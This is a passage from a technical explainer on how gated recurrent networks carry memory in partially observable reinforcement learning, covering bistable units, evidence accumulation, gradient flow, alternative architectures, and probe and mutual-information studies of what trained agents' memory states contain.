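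Each unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and its candidate. If u is near 0, the unit keeps its old value, and if u is near 1, the candidate replaces it. The reset gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. Because every unit has its own gates, some can hold a value for many steps while others change constantly.

Papers differ on whether an update gate near 1 keeps the old state or replaces it. It keeps the old state in Cho and colleagues' version and in the documentation for PyTorch's widely used *GRU* implementation. For efficiency, PyTorch also applies the reset gate after multiplying by V_c instead of before. Chung and colleagues tried both orders in preliminary experiments and found they performed equally well.

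A GRU takes the same inputs as the belief update, which are the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. The belief update multiplies and rescales probabilities using the environment's T and O. A GRU instead uses learned weights, squeezes values into a fixed range and takes averages, and its formula doesn't force m to be a probability distribution.

### Holding one bit

A single unit is enough to remember the sign in the T-maze. Set all the V weights to zero, so that the gate and the candidate depend only on the current observation, and choose the other weights to give these values:

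| Observation | Input to the gate | u | Input to the candidate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign up | 4.6 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.995 |
| sign down | 4.6 | 0.99 | −3 | −0.995 |
| corridor or junction | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The sign sets the stored value close to +1 or −1. After that the gate is almost closed, but σ never reaches 0, so 1% of the value leaks away at every step. Starting from 1, 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61 remains after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100. Changing the gate's input from −4.6 to −6.9 cuts the leak to 0.1% per step, so about 0.95 remains after 50 steps.

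The update gate therefore sets a time constant. With a leak of u per step, the memory falls to about 37% of its original value after 1/u steps. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes gates in general as a way to learn such time constants from data.

Whether a faded value is still useful depends on the policy that reads it. Suppose the policy goes up at the junction with probability σ(10m). In an "up" maze with a 1% leak, that probability is 0.998 after 50 steps, 0.975 after 100 and only 0.52 after 500. After 500 steps, the memory state still carries the full bit, because m is positive in every "up" maze and negative in every "down" maze, but its size is only 0.0066, so this policy acts almost at random. A policy that multiplied m by 1,000 instead of 10 would still almost always turn the right way, as long as nothing else had disturbed the unit by even 0.01.

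### Holding a bit indefinitely

The leak pulls the unit towards zero only because the candidate is zero in the corridor. If the candidate is tanh(2m) instead, the unit's value m stops changing when m = tanh(2m), which has three solutions: 0 and about ±0.96. Zero is unstable because tanh(2m) is about 2m for small m, so a small value grows. The other two are stable. With the gate fully open, a unit reduced to 0.5 returns through 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 to 0.96. With the gate nearly closed, it recovers more slowly. The resting values do not depend on u, because averaging m with a candidate equal to m gives m.

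Such a unit is bistable, meaning it settles at one of two values and stays there until a strong enough input pushes it to the other. If another signal adds a constant x to the candidate's input, giving tanh(2m + x), the positive resting value survives until x falls below about −0.53. At that threshold, the curve tanh(2m + x) just touches the line m, at m ≈ 0.71, and for any lower x only the negative resting value remains. The unit can therefore keep its value through a corridor full of weak distractions.

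Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) built a cell around this property in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*. They replace the GRU's candidate with tanh(W x + a ⊙ m), where the learned feedback a lies between 0 and 2. A unit has one resting value if a ≤ 1 and two if a > 1. A single GRU unit can also have two stable states, as Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) had already found in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion argue that a GRU lacks this ability because its reset gate never exceeds 1, but the weight V_c multiplies whatever the reset gate lets through, so V_c = 2 and r near 1 give tanh(2m). The bistable cell differs from a GRU in that every unit can easily reach strong feedback on itself without learning a large weight.

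Jordan and colleagues also mapped what two interacting GRU units can do. They found arrangements with up to five stable points, as well as sustained oscillations, but no continuous line of stable points, only stretches where the state drifts very slowly. A small GRU can thus hold one of several alternatives for as long as necessary, but its stored value for a continuous quantity, such as a distance or a speed, will tend to drift.

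### Adding up noisy evidence

The sign in the T-maze is always right, but when observations are noisy, the memory has to combine many of them. A convenient quantity to track is the log-odds, L = ln(P(1)/P(0)). If a hidden variable never changes and each reading is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to L for every reading of "1" and subtracts the same amount for every "0".

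A GRU unit can approximate this sum if its gate stays open and its candidate is tanh(m + 0.05) after a "1" and tanh(m − 0.05) after a "0". Near zero, tanh(y) is almost equal to y, so each step of 0.05 represents 1.39 units of log-odds. Two readings of "1" bring the unit to 0.0996, very close to the correct 0.1. Ten bring it to 0.41 instead of the correct 0.5, and further readings of "1" never raise it above about 0.50.

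This saturation can give the unit the wrong sign. After 30 readings of "1" and then 9 of "0", the unit is negative even though the evidence still favours 1 by 21 readings. A step of 0.005 raises the ceiling only about fivefold, from about 10 readings to 49, and makes the values that the policy must tell apart ten times closer together. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain why no choice of weights removes the ceiling. The tanh and the averaging confine a GRU unit to values between −1 and 1, so with finite precision it cannot count without limit.

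A ceiling is correct, however, if the hidden variable can change. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) derive the exact update in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, a study of human decisions. If the variable flips with probability H at each step, then

```
L_t  = ψ(L_{t−1}) + evidence_t
ψ(L) = L + ln(K + e^{−L}) − ln(K + e^{L}),    K = (1 − H)/H
```

When H = 0, the two logarithms cancel and the update is pure addition. Otherwise old evidence gradually loses its influence, and the magnitude of ψ never exceeds ln K, however long the readings agree. This limit is about 2.2 for the variable that flips with probability 0.1.

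A GRU unit comes close to this calculation if it stores m = 2b − 1, where b is the belief that the variable is 1. In these terms the exact update is m_t = tanh(artanh(0.8 m_{t−1}) ± 0.69), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A unit with an open gate can compute tanh(0.9 m_{t−1} ± 0.69), which gives nearly the same answers:

| Readings so far | Exact belief in 1 | Belief stored by the GRU unit |
|---|---|---|
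| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| an endless run of 1s | 0.96 | 0.95 |

If the sensor stops giving readings and the input shows this, the gates can change how the unit updates. With r near 0, the candidate is 0, and with u = 0.2, the unit loses a fifth of its value at each step, as the exact belief does.

One number is enough here only because the agent knows how reliable each reading is. In Xiao (2026), *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, the hidden variable is −1 or +1, and each reading adds noise whose standard deviation varies between episodes, from 0.3 to 1.2. Readings of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have the same sum as readings of 2.5, −0.9 and 1.4, but the second set suggests a much noisier sensor and should make the agent less confident. A sum of 3 would mean log-odds of 67 if the noise were known to be 0.3, but only 4.2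 if it were known to be 1.2.

The exact belief in this task depends on the number of readings, their sum and the sum of their squares, so a unit that stores only the sum lacks some of the information needed to compute it. This may have little effect on reward. Xiao compared a policy that receives a running measure of uncertainty with one that receives only a summary of the evidence. On average, the policy with the uncertainty measure earned 0.919 and the other earned 0.924. On episodes noisier than those in training, they earned 0.650 and 0.643, respectively. Both differences are smaller than the reported spread.

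When there are many related hidden variables, an exact belief soon requires more numbers than any fixed-size vector can hold, so a GRU has to drop or merge some of them. It can do this with little loss of accuracy. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained GRUs with 11 units to predict a sequence whose hidden probability kept changing, and they reached 99% of optimal accuracy.

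### What a GRU can do and what it learns

The weights in the examples above were set by hand, except those in Foucault and Meyniel's networks. The hand-set weights prove that a GRU can perform these calculations, but training may not find them.

One of Vecoven and colleagues' tests makes the gap visible. A network receives a sequence of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and must output the first of them at the end. Always answering 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. After 30,000 training steps, averaged over three runs, the errors were:

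| Further steps to the end | GRU | LSTM | Bistable cell | Bistable cell whose gates read the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.0009 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |

At 600 steps the GRUs had learned almost nothing, although each had 200 units. Storing only the sign of the first number would have lowered the error to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

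Yet two GRU units can solve the task. The first unit starts at 0, jumps to 1 after one step, and stays there because its candidate is constant. The second unit's gate has an input of 10 while the first unit is at 0 and −10 afterwards, and its candidate is tanh(0.1x). The second unit therefore stores the first number at about a tenth of its value and then leaks only 0.0045% a step. After 600 steps 97% of the stored value remains, and multiplying it by 10 gives an error of about 0.001. The GRU therefore failed this test because training didn't find a solution that exists, while the bistable cells did better because training could find one in them.

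### How training reaches the memory

In reinforcement learning, nobody provides the correct memory state, so the network has to learn what to remember from errors in values or actions. In a recurrent Q-network, the GRU processes the history and a further layer turns m_t into an estimate of Q for each action. Training uses the Q-learning rule to adjust the network's weights, moving the estimate towards a target value that is treated as fixed. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone introduced the deep recurrent Q-network, which combines this rule with a store of past experience. In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

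In the T-maze, only the error at the junction requires the sign, because the optimal values in the corridor do not depend on it. To change how the network stored the sign, training must work out how a small change in the memory 50 steps earlier would have changed that error. Backpropagation through time does this by treating the repeated update as one deep network, with a layer for each step, and multiplying the effects of successive steps. For a single unit, the effect of one step is

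```
∂m_t/∂m_{t−1} = (1 − u) + u ∂c/∂m_{t−1} + (c − m_{t−1}) ∂u/∂m_{t−1}
```

The first term comes from the part of the old value that the unit keeps. Chung and colleagues call this additive path a shortcut through time. Older recurrent networks lacked it because they replaced the whole memory at every step. The hand-built T-maze unit has only this term, so the gradient (the measured effect) shrinks by 1% per step and 61% of it remains at the end of the corridor.

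A new network preserves much less of the gradient. PyTorch draws all of a GRU's initial weights and offsets from the range ±1/√n, where n is the number of units. With 100 units, the gates therefore start near 0.5, and over 50 steps the shortcut alone passes on 0.5^50, or about 10^−15, of the gradient. The error at the junction can then teach the gate to close only if the gate is already nearly closed. Training can overcome this by learning from shorter gaps first, if the task has any. A designer can also start some of the gates nearly closed by giving them an offset such as −4.6.

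A GRU unit can store a bit reliably and still pass back almost no gradient. For example, a unit with the candidate tanh(2m) can hold its bit by resting at m = 0.96. There, the candidate changes only 0.17 times as much as m, so with u = 0.5 each step passes on about 0.58 of the gradient, and 50 steps pass on about 2 × 10^−12 of it. The gradient vanishes because it measures the effect of a small disturbance, and the unit stays stable by shrinking small disturbances.

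The problem is most severe in the memory cell from *Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026). Each unit has just two possible values, and it either keeps its value exactly or replaces it. The gradient passes through in full when the unit keeps its value and not at all when the unit replaces it. *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* (Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) changes the replacement step so that it adds to the old value. On a task where the network reads an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, this raised the accuracy of a version with 32 units from about 30% to 96%. With pure addition, though, an update no longer erases the unit's old value.

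### Cutting long histories into pieces

Backpropagation through time has to keep the intermediate results of every step, so long histories use a lot of computer memory. Many programs therefore truncate it, passing gradients back only a fixed number of steps. If the limit is 20 in a T-maze of length 50, the network still carries its memory state forward through the whole corridor, but the error at the junction never reaches the step where the agent saw the sign. The agent can learn to use information about the sign that its network happens to retain, but that error can't train the network to store that information.

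When an agent learns from stored experience, a training sequence may begin in the middle of an episode, and the program then has to choose the network's first memory state. PyTorch uses zeros by default, which in the T-maze corridor means the network has no record of the sign. The program could instead save the memory state that the agent had when it acted. But the weights have changed since then, so a network that once stored "up" as +1 may now store it as −1.

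A burn-in period partly fixes this by first running the network over some earlier steps, without learning from them, so that it has time to replace the outdated state. R2D2, a 2019 system by Kapturowski and co-workers, combined burn-in with saved memory states. How well burn-in works depends on how fast the memory forgets. If the memory leaks 1% per step, 67% of an initial error remains after 40 steps, and a bistable unit might never correct it. Burn-in over corridor squares also cannot recover a sign that appeared before them.

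Programs can avoid the problem by using sequences that start at the beginning of the episode and run up to a maximum length, as Lambrechts and colleagues did with their recurrent Q-networks. Another common choice is a recurrent form of proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) uses it with separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critic. Proximal policy optimization learns from experience the agent has just collected and then discards it, so saved memory states have little time to become outdated and burn-in matters less. Truncation still limits how far back the gradient can reach.

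### Other ways to carry information forward

The main alternatives to a GRU differ in what they keep, in how much work each step takes and in whether the update is linear in memory, meaning that the new memory is the old one times some factor plus a term from the input:

| Architecture | Carried forward | Work per step when acting | Linear in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | one vector | fixed | no |
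| LSTM | two vectors, the cell and the output | fixed, about a third more than a GRU with as many units | no |
| minGRU | one vector | fixed | yes |
| State-space model | one vector, sometimes of complex numbers | fixed | yes |
| Transformer | stored results for every past step in its window | grows with the number of stored steps | no recursive update |

An LSTM updates its cell by cell_t = f ⊙ cell_{t−1} + i ⊙ c, where f and i are separate gates. When both are near 1, the LSTM adds nearly all of the candidate c while keeping nearly all of the old value. A GRU cannot do this because its two weights must sum to 1. An LSTM can therefore keep a running total of log-odds well beyond the point where a GRU unit saturates. A third gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

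Weiss and colleagues tested counting by training networks to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to 256, while the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at 39, well inside its training range. But the ability to count does not make an LSTM better at holding a value. In Vecoven and colleagues' test, the LSTMs failed at 50 steps, while the GRUs did well.

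The minGRU computes its gate and candidate from the current input alone, so for a given input, its update is linear in memory. The update of a state-space model, m_t = A m_{t−1} + B x_t, is linear in the same sense. A is fixed in some state-space models and depends on the input in others, such as Mamba-2.

Linear updates make training faster. Applying m → a₁m + b₁ and then m → a₂m + b₂ is the same as applying m → a₂a₁m + (a₂b₁ + b₂) once, so a computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 steps to one in 10 rounds, whereas a GRU normally has to process them in order. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) describes this procedure, called the associative scan, for agents. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train nonlinear networks in parallel too, so their disadvantage may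 not be permanent.

Linearity also removes some of the GRU's abilities. A single minGRU layer can use the leaky T-maze memory but not the candidate tanh(2m), because its candidate doesn't depend on m. De Geeter and colleagues note that such cells, like standard state-space models, have only one resting state for a given input, so their memory always fades unless a gate closes completely. This hardly matters for a corridor of 50 squares, because a leak of 0.1% is small enough.

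A second limitation is that the gate in a one-layer minGRU cannot depend on what the agent already remembers. Suppose a T-maze shows two signs in a row and only the first is valid. A GRU can close its gate once it has stored the first sign, but a one-layer minGRU that starts from zero gives the first sign a weight of u(1 − u) and the second a weight of u, so the invalid sign always counts for more. Further layers can help because their gates can depend on the memory of the layer below.

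A transformer stores each step, so it does not need to select in advance what to keep. At the junction, it can compare the current step with every stored step and draw information directly from the one where the sign appeared. The gradient takes the same direct route, so it does not have to pass through 50 successive updates. However, each new step requires more comparisons than the last. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, each attention layer makes about 500,000 comparisons, while a GRU layer makes 1,000 updates of constant size. Most implementations therefore limit the window of stored steps, and a transformer completely loses a sign that falls outside it.

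## What trained networks contain: probes and information measurements

A GRU with hand-set weights can hold a bit or track a belief, but a trained one may do something else. To find out what a trained agent remembers, researchers record its memory state at many steps, look up the hidden variables in the simulator, and measure how closely the two are related. Some train a probe to predict one hidden variable from the memory state. Others estimate the mutual information between the memory state and the belief.

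### Probes and their controls

An experimenter trains a probe on a network's features while keeping the network's weights fixed. In the T-maze, a linear probe for the treasure's side would compute a weighted sum of the components of the memory state m and predict "up" when the sum exceeds a threshold. If the probe is right on nearly every new episode, m encodes the side in a form that a single layer of the policy could also use.

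A probe can score well even when the network's memory doesn't hold the information being tested, so it needs controls. The simplest is to compare its score with the score for always giving the most common answer. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, random noise affected a quarter of the GRU agents' messages after they had left the sender. One probe was trained to predict, from the sender's memory state at that same step, whether noise had affected the message. It was right 70% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but worse than the 75% from always answering "no noise", so it found no sign of the noise in the sender's memory.

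The test set should consist of whole episodes not used to train the probe. Memory states one step apart are often nearly identical, so if the training and test sets share episodes, a flexible probe can identify the episode and repeat the answer it learned in training.

A third control is an untrained network of the same design, run on the same histories. Even random weights mix each input into the memory, where a trace of it may last a long time. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* froze the recurrent weights of GRUs at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. These agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps, and they matched fully trained ones on most tasks. A variable that a probe can decode might therefore be just as decodable without training the recurrent weights.

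The experimenter must also hold the current observation fixed, as in the criterion for carrying a hidden variable. In the T-maze, this means training and testing the probe only on corridor squares, where the observation is always the same.

The size of the probe also affects what its success shows. Suppose an agent has seen two signs and stores each as +1 or −1 in its own unit. A linear probe can correctly classify whether the signs match for at most three of the four possible combinations, while a probe with one hidden layer can do so for all four. The larger probe compares the signs itself, so its success doesn't show that the agent's network has compared them.

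### Estimating mutual information

A probe looks for one variable in one form, while mutual information counts every kind of dependence. Its formula requires the probability of each memory state, however, and nobody can tabulate that for a vector of 32 continuous numbers. Lambrechts and colleagues instead used a neural estimator that Belghazi and co-workers introduced in 2018. It trains a separate network T to give high scores to true pairs, in which the memory state and the belief come from the same step, and low scores to pairs that the experimenter has shuffled. In bits, any such scoring function gives a lower bound:

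```
I(m; b) ≥ E_true[ T(m, b) ] − log₂ E_shuffled[ 2^T(m, b) ]
```

For example, suppose the memory state holds the sign in the T-maze and b is the belief about the treasure's side. True pairs always match, and shuffled pairs match half the time. If T gives 1 to a match and a very large negative number to a mismatch, the first term is 1 and the second is log₂(½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 0, so the bound is 1 bit, which is the correct value. If T scores every pair 0, the bound is 0 bits. Training moves T from this uninformative scoring towards the one that gives 1 bit.

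A poorly trained T makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because Lambrechts and colleagues' formula averages over the same 10,000 samples used to train T, and T may partly memorise them. The plain T-maze allows a check because the correct maximum is known there.

Both instruments require the true hidden variables or the exact belief, which experimenters can rarely obtain outside a simulator.

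### Information and return in five kinds of network

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues published the founding study of this kind, testing whether recurrent Q-networks, which learn only to estimate action values, come to encode the belief. They compared an LSTM, a GRU, the two bistable cells from the memory test described earlier, and a minimal gated unit, a GRU reduced to a single gate. Each network had two recurrent layers of 32 units. They trained each one four times in every environment and estimated the information between memory state and belief at intervals during training.

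Three of the environments were T-mazes: one with a corridor of 50 squares, one with 100, and a stochastic one with 50 in which each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. The other two were versions of the Mountain Hike, where the agent crosses hilly terrain towards a summit. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude, and its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative. In the varying version, the agent also starts facing one of four directions and cannot observe which. Because positions on the mountain are continuous, the researchers represented the belief by a set of sampled states.

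Information and return rose together during training in all five environments:

| Environment | Linear correlation, all networks | Rank correlation, all networks | Linear, GRU only | Rank, GRU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 squares | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| T-maze, 100 squares | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Stochastic T-maze | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
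| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

A linear correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line, while a rank correlation of 1 would mean only that more information always goes with a higher return.

In the 50-square maze, the bistable cells had the most information and the highest returns, while the LSTM did poorly on both measures. At 100 squares, the GRU also had difficulty reaching the maximum return, and its information rose more slowly than that of the cells that succeeded. This is consistent with the GRU's difficulty remembering a random number over long gaps.

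These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because training raises both quantities, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other, and because many of the points come from the same run. The comparison between cells avoids the first problem, but it involves only five cells with four runs each. In the ordinary Mountain Hike, the GRU's rank correlation was 0.14, so its information was a poor predictor of which of its policies were better.

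The results extended beyond the histories that the learned policy produces. When the researchers made the GRU agents act at random some or all of the time, the information still rose over the course of training, though it was lower when the agents acted more randomly. The researchers suggest that this is because estimating values generally requires a richer summary of the history than choosing actions does, and because exploration had already exposed the networks to varied histories.

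### What a total in bits leaves out

In the 50-square T-maze, the belief contains 6.67 bits of information, which is the most the memory state can carry about it. The best networks' memory states carried about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

It is tempting to conclude that an agent needs 5 bits to solve the maze. But most of the total describes the agent's position, which takes log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, and only 1 bit describes the treasure's side. Three possible memories illustrate the difference:

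| What the memory state records | Information about the belief | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Position, without the sign | 5.67 bits | 0.71 |
| The sign, and whether the agent is at the junction | 1.14 bits | 1.46 |
| Position and the sign | 6.67 bits | 1.46 |

The agent with the 5.67-bit memory turns the wrong way half the time, even though that memory is above the observed threshold. The 1.14-bit memory is enough for optimal behaviour. The threshold therefore reflects what these networks learned rather than what the task requires. The networks probably recorded position because they were learning Q-values, which depend on the distance to the junction.

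A high enough total does show that a network has information about the treasure's side. Position can account for at most 5.67 bits, so an accurate estimate of 6.5 implies at least 0.83 bits about the side. In the 100-square maze, the belief has 7.66 bits, position accounts for up to 6.66 of them, and the best networks reached about 7.0. That guarantees only about 0.34 bits about the side. But those networks turned the correct way, so they must have held almost the whole bit. Most of the shortfall from 7.66 bits must therefore come from their record of position or from the estimator.

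An experimenter could avoid this arithmetic with a direct measurement, either by estimating the information about the side with the position held fixed or by training a probe to predict the side on corridor squares.

### Information the agent does not need

Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether training removes useless information. They added one or four extra variables to the T-maze and the Mountain Hike. Each variable follows a random walk that doesn't affect the rewards, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. As training went on, the GRU's memory state held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal.

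With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the GRU held more information about them after training than about all the relevant ones together. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of information in the four irrelevant variables, each of which is a random walk.

The current observation probably supplies much of the measured information about the irrelevant variables. The exact belief about each random walk is a bell curve, and its centre eventually moves 62% of the way towards each new reading. By step 25, the latest reading alone carries about 3.1 bits about that centre, or 12.4 bits for four variables, compared with 6.67 bits for the entire T-maze belief. A network could therefore score high on the irrelevant variables by passing the current reading through, without remembering anything about them. Holding the current observation fixed would distinguish this from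 memory, but the study measured mutual information without doing so.

The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the final totals. It agrees with the theory that value-sufficient features can drop anything that never affects reward, and it suggests that training on values pushes a GRU to do so. However, one of the bistable cells did not lose information about irrelevant variables in the T-maze, even when there was only one. With four irrelevant variables, neither that cell nor the LSTM came close to the optimal return.

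### Reading out beliefs and private variables

A network's memory state may contain a lot of information about the belief without allowing anyone to reconstruct the belief itself. *Echo of Bayes*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, used probes to test whether the belief could be reconstructed from recurrent networks that had learned their memory functions without a model of the environment. It studied two environments in which the experimenter knew the true state and the agent did not. In both, the probes recovered belief distributions from the memory state that closely matched the exact ones.

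This is a stricter test than predicting the most likely state, because the probe must also recover how uncertain the agent should be. The paper's hypothesis is that such networks carry out approximate Bayesian inference. Decoding supports this hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the probe may be doing the inference itself. In the flipping-variable example, a flexible probe could work out the belief almost exactly from a memory that only stored the last ten readings.

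*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* used linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. The probes decoded each agent's own variable perfectly throughout the episode, although the variable appeared in the agent's input only at step 0.

For the partner's variable, accuracy reached 0.999 by step 2, but the latest message might have supplied the value. The agents' behaviour suggests that they remembered it. Each agent received a small penalty for speaking, and in several runs they were silent most of the time, so the latest message was often empty. Even so, the actions that depended on the partner's variable were correct 91% of the time. The maximum possible is about 93%, because an agent has to guess at the first step.

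The memory state also held the message the agent meant to send, which a probe recovered perfectly. The probe recovered the message actually transmitted, after the noise, only 75% of the time, as expected, because the network had no access to the noise at that point.

### Memory as a value gradient

A memory state may track something other than the belief. Leeftink and colleagues propose that in continuous control it tracks the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the expected future cost would change if the hidden state shifted slightly.

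The idea comes from optimal control, where this gradient is called the co-state. Take a system with one hidden variable s, which changes at the rate f(s) + g·a when the agent applies the action a. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable future cost, λ = dV/ds its gradient, and ½Ra² the cost of the action. The action affects the total cost, per unit of time, by

```
½ R a² + λ g a
```

The first term is the action's own cost, and the second is how much the action changes the future cost by moving s. The sum is lowest when Ra + λg = 0, so the best action is a = −gλ/R. If g is known, an agent that knows λ needs no other information about s to choose its action.

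The equation for how λ changes over time is linear in λ, apart from an added term. The minGRU and state-space models have memory updates of the same form, so when the state is fully observed, they could compute λ exactly with suitable weights. The updates in GRUs and LSTMs do not have this form.

Leeftink and colleagues tested the idea on a two-variable model of a nerve cell. The agent has to bring this oscillating system to rest while observing only a noisy voltage. They computed 500 optimal trajectories and their true value gradients, and trained ten agents of each kind. They fitted a linear probe to 80% of the trajectories and tested it on the rest, reporting R², the share of the variation the probe explains.

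A linear probe could predict the gradient fairly well even from a memory state that only tracked the hidden state perfectly, because the gradient is a function of the hidden state. A linear fit from the true state gives an R² of 0.870. The researchers use this value as a baseline for comparison, treating it as the ceiling for pure state tracking, and recompute it for the states each policy visits.

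They also trained agents with an extra loss that pushes a linear readout of the actor's memory state towards the gradient of the critic's value estimate. The critic doesn't have access to the true state either, so they used its gradient with respect to the current observation as a substitute.

| Network | Value gradient, reward only | Value gradient, with extra loss | Hidden state, reward only | Hidden state, with extra loss |
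|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | 0.932 | 0.810 | 0.971 |
| GRU | 0.870 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.985 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Selective state-space model (S6) | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.974 |

Trained on reward alone, the GRU scored 0.870, about what would be expected from state tracking alone. Of the six architectures tested, only S6 clearly exceeded its ceiling without the extra loss. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that most networks do not develop the gradient structure on their own, and that the training objective matters more than the architecture. The GRU's score of 0.950 shows that it can learn to carry the gradient when the training objective requires it.

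Exceeding the ceiling is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the ceiling applies only to a linear fit from two numbers. A GRU with 64 units could encode nonlinear functions of the state, such as its square, which would help a linear probe predict the gradient even if the network had no special tendency to track the gradient. The extra loss also raised the accuracy for the hidden state, so better state tracking explains part of the gain.

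The loss did improve control. On a simulated running robot without velocity readings, GRU agents got higher returns with the loss at all four strengths tested. The loss also raised the average returns of the GRU, the LSTM and S6 on two simulated humanoids. The Berkeley humanoid follows steering commands over rough ground, and the Unitree H1 must also keep a prescribed gait. The GRU had the lowest returns of the three, and its training on the Berkeley humanoid was unstable without the loss. On the H1, the LSTM gained the most and had the best result, while S6, the strongest without the loss, gained only a little. These results support using the loss in training, but they don't show what a memory state contains without it.

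Leeftink and colleagues describe this account and the belief account as "nested rather than opposed". In their view, the belief determines what the memory may use, and the gradient is the part of the belief that the action requires. In systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, their memory state is the mean of the belief multiplied by a fixed matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the gradient and the mean contain the same information, so a linear probe that can decode one can decode the other, and no probing experiment could distinguish the two accounts.

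In tasks like the T-maze, the value gradient can miss information that the agent needs to remember. The maze's states are discrete, so there is no gradient, but the nearest equivalent is the difference in value between a maze with the treasure up and one with the treasure down. For an agent that knows the state, this difference is zero all along the corridor. A recurrent network that kept only this difference would therefore lose the cue to the treasure's location before reaching the junction. The value-gradient account thus suits continuous control better than tasks in which the agent must keep a cue that will matter only later.

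### From decodable to used

A probe can decode a variable from an agent's memory even if the policy doesn't use it. If one unit holds the sign and the policy gives that unit a weight of zero, the probe will be right every time and the agent only half the time. The communicating GRU agents came close to this when tested with an input value that had never occurred in training. Their memory states still acquired the partner's variable from its messages, but the accuracy of their actions fell to near chance because the unfamiliar input disrupted the step from memory to action.

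To show that an agent uses the information in its memory, an experimenter has to change the memory and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. In the T-maze, one could run an "up" episode and a "down" episode to the same corridor square, swap the two memory states, and let both agents continue. If each agent then turns the way the other's sign pointed, the memory state controls the turn. As a control, the experimenter should also swap states between two "up" episodes, which should change nothing.

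Exchanging the whole vector has a limitation. If the policy depends only on the observation and the memory state, an agent with a new memory state must behave exactly as the donor would have from that square. The test can therefore show that the agent kept the sign in memory and not somewhere else, but not which part of the memory held it. A finer test changes only the direction w that a linear probe uses to read the sign. For a recipient A and a donor B:

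```
m_A′ = m_A + [ w · (m_B − m_A) / (w · w) ] w
```

The probe now decodes B's sign from A's memory state, and the components of that state perpendicular to w are unchanged. If the agent still turns as before, the probe was decoding a copy of the sign that the policy doesn't use.

An agent can store information in its surroundings instead of its internal memory, for instance by walking along one wall or the other. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) tested for this by changing the environment in the middle of an episode. One agent returned to its original wall and collected the reward, so it must have remembered which wall was correct. A second agent had used the environment as its memory, and its method generalised poorly.

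Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, also intervened on an agent's memory. They trained a GRU agent to find its way through mazes on a 10 × 10 grid while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The agent attempted the same maze repeatedly and kept its memory state between attempts. It typically explored for about 250 steps before settling on a good route, but needed only about 50 when the researchers started it with a memory state from a run that had already solved the maze.

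They then looked for the part of the memory state responsible. They found the directions in memory most strongly correlated with the shape of the agent's route, kept those, and replaced all the others with random values. The agent still needed only about 50 steps. When they randomised the route-related directions and kept the rest, it went back to about 250. Random values might slow the agent simply by putting its network into an unfamiliar state, but randomising the other directions did not slow it, so the route-related ones probably contained the knowledge that the agent used.

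Li and colleagues also ran a control for the correlations. They generated random memory states that would produce the same actions as the trained agent's. In the trained GRU, ten separate directions had correlations above 0.7 with the routes, but in the random states the correlations dropped sharply after the first three directions. Choosing the right actions therefore explains only a small part of the match. Their intervention inserted a correct memory where the agent had none, so it wasn't quite the swap test. Inserting a memory from a different maze would have tested whether the agent follows a wrong memory.

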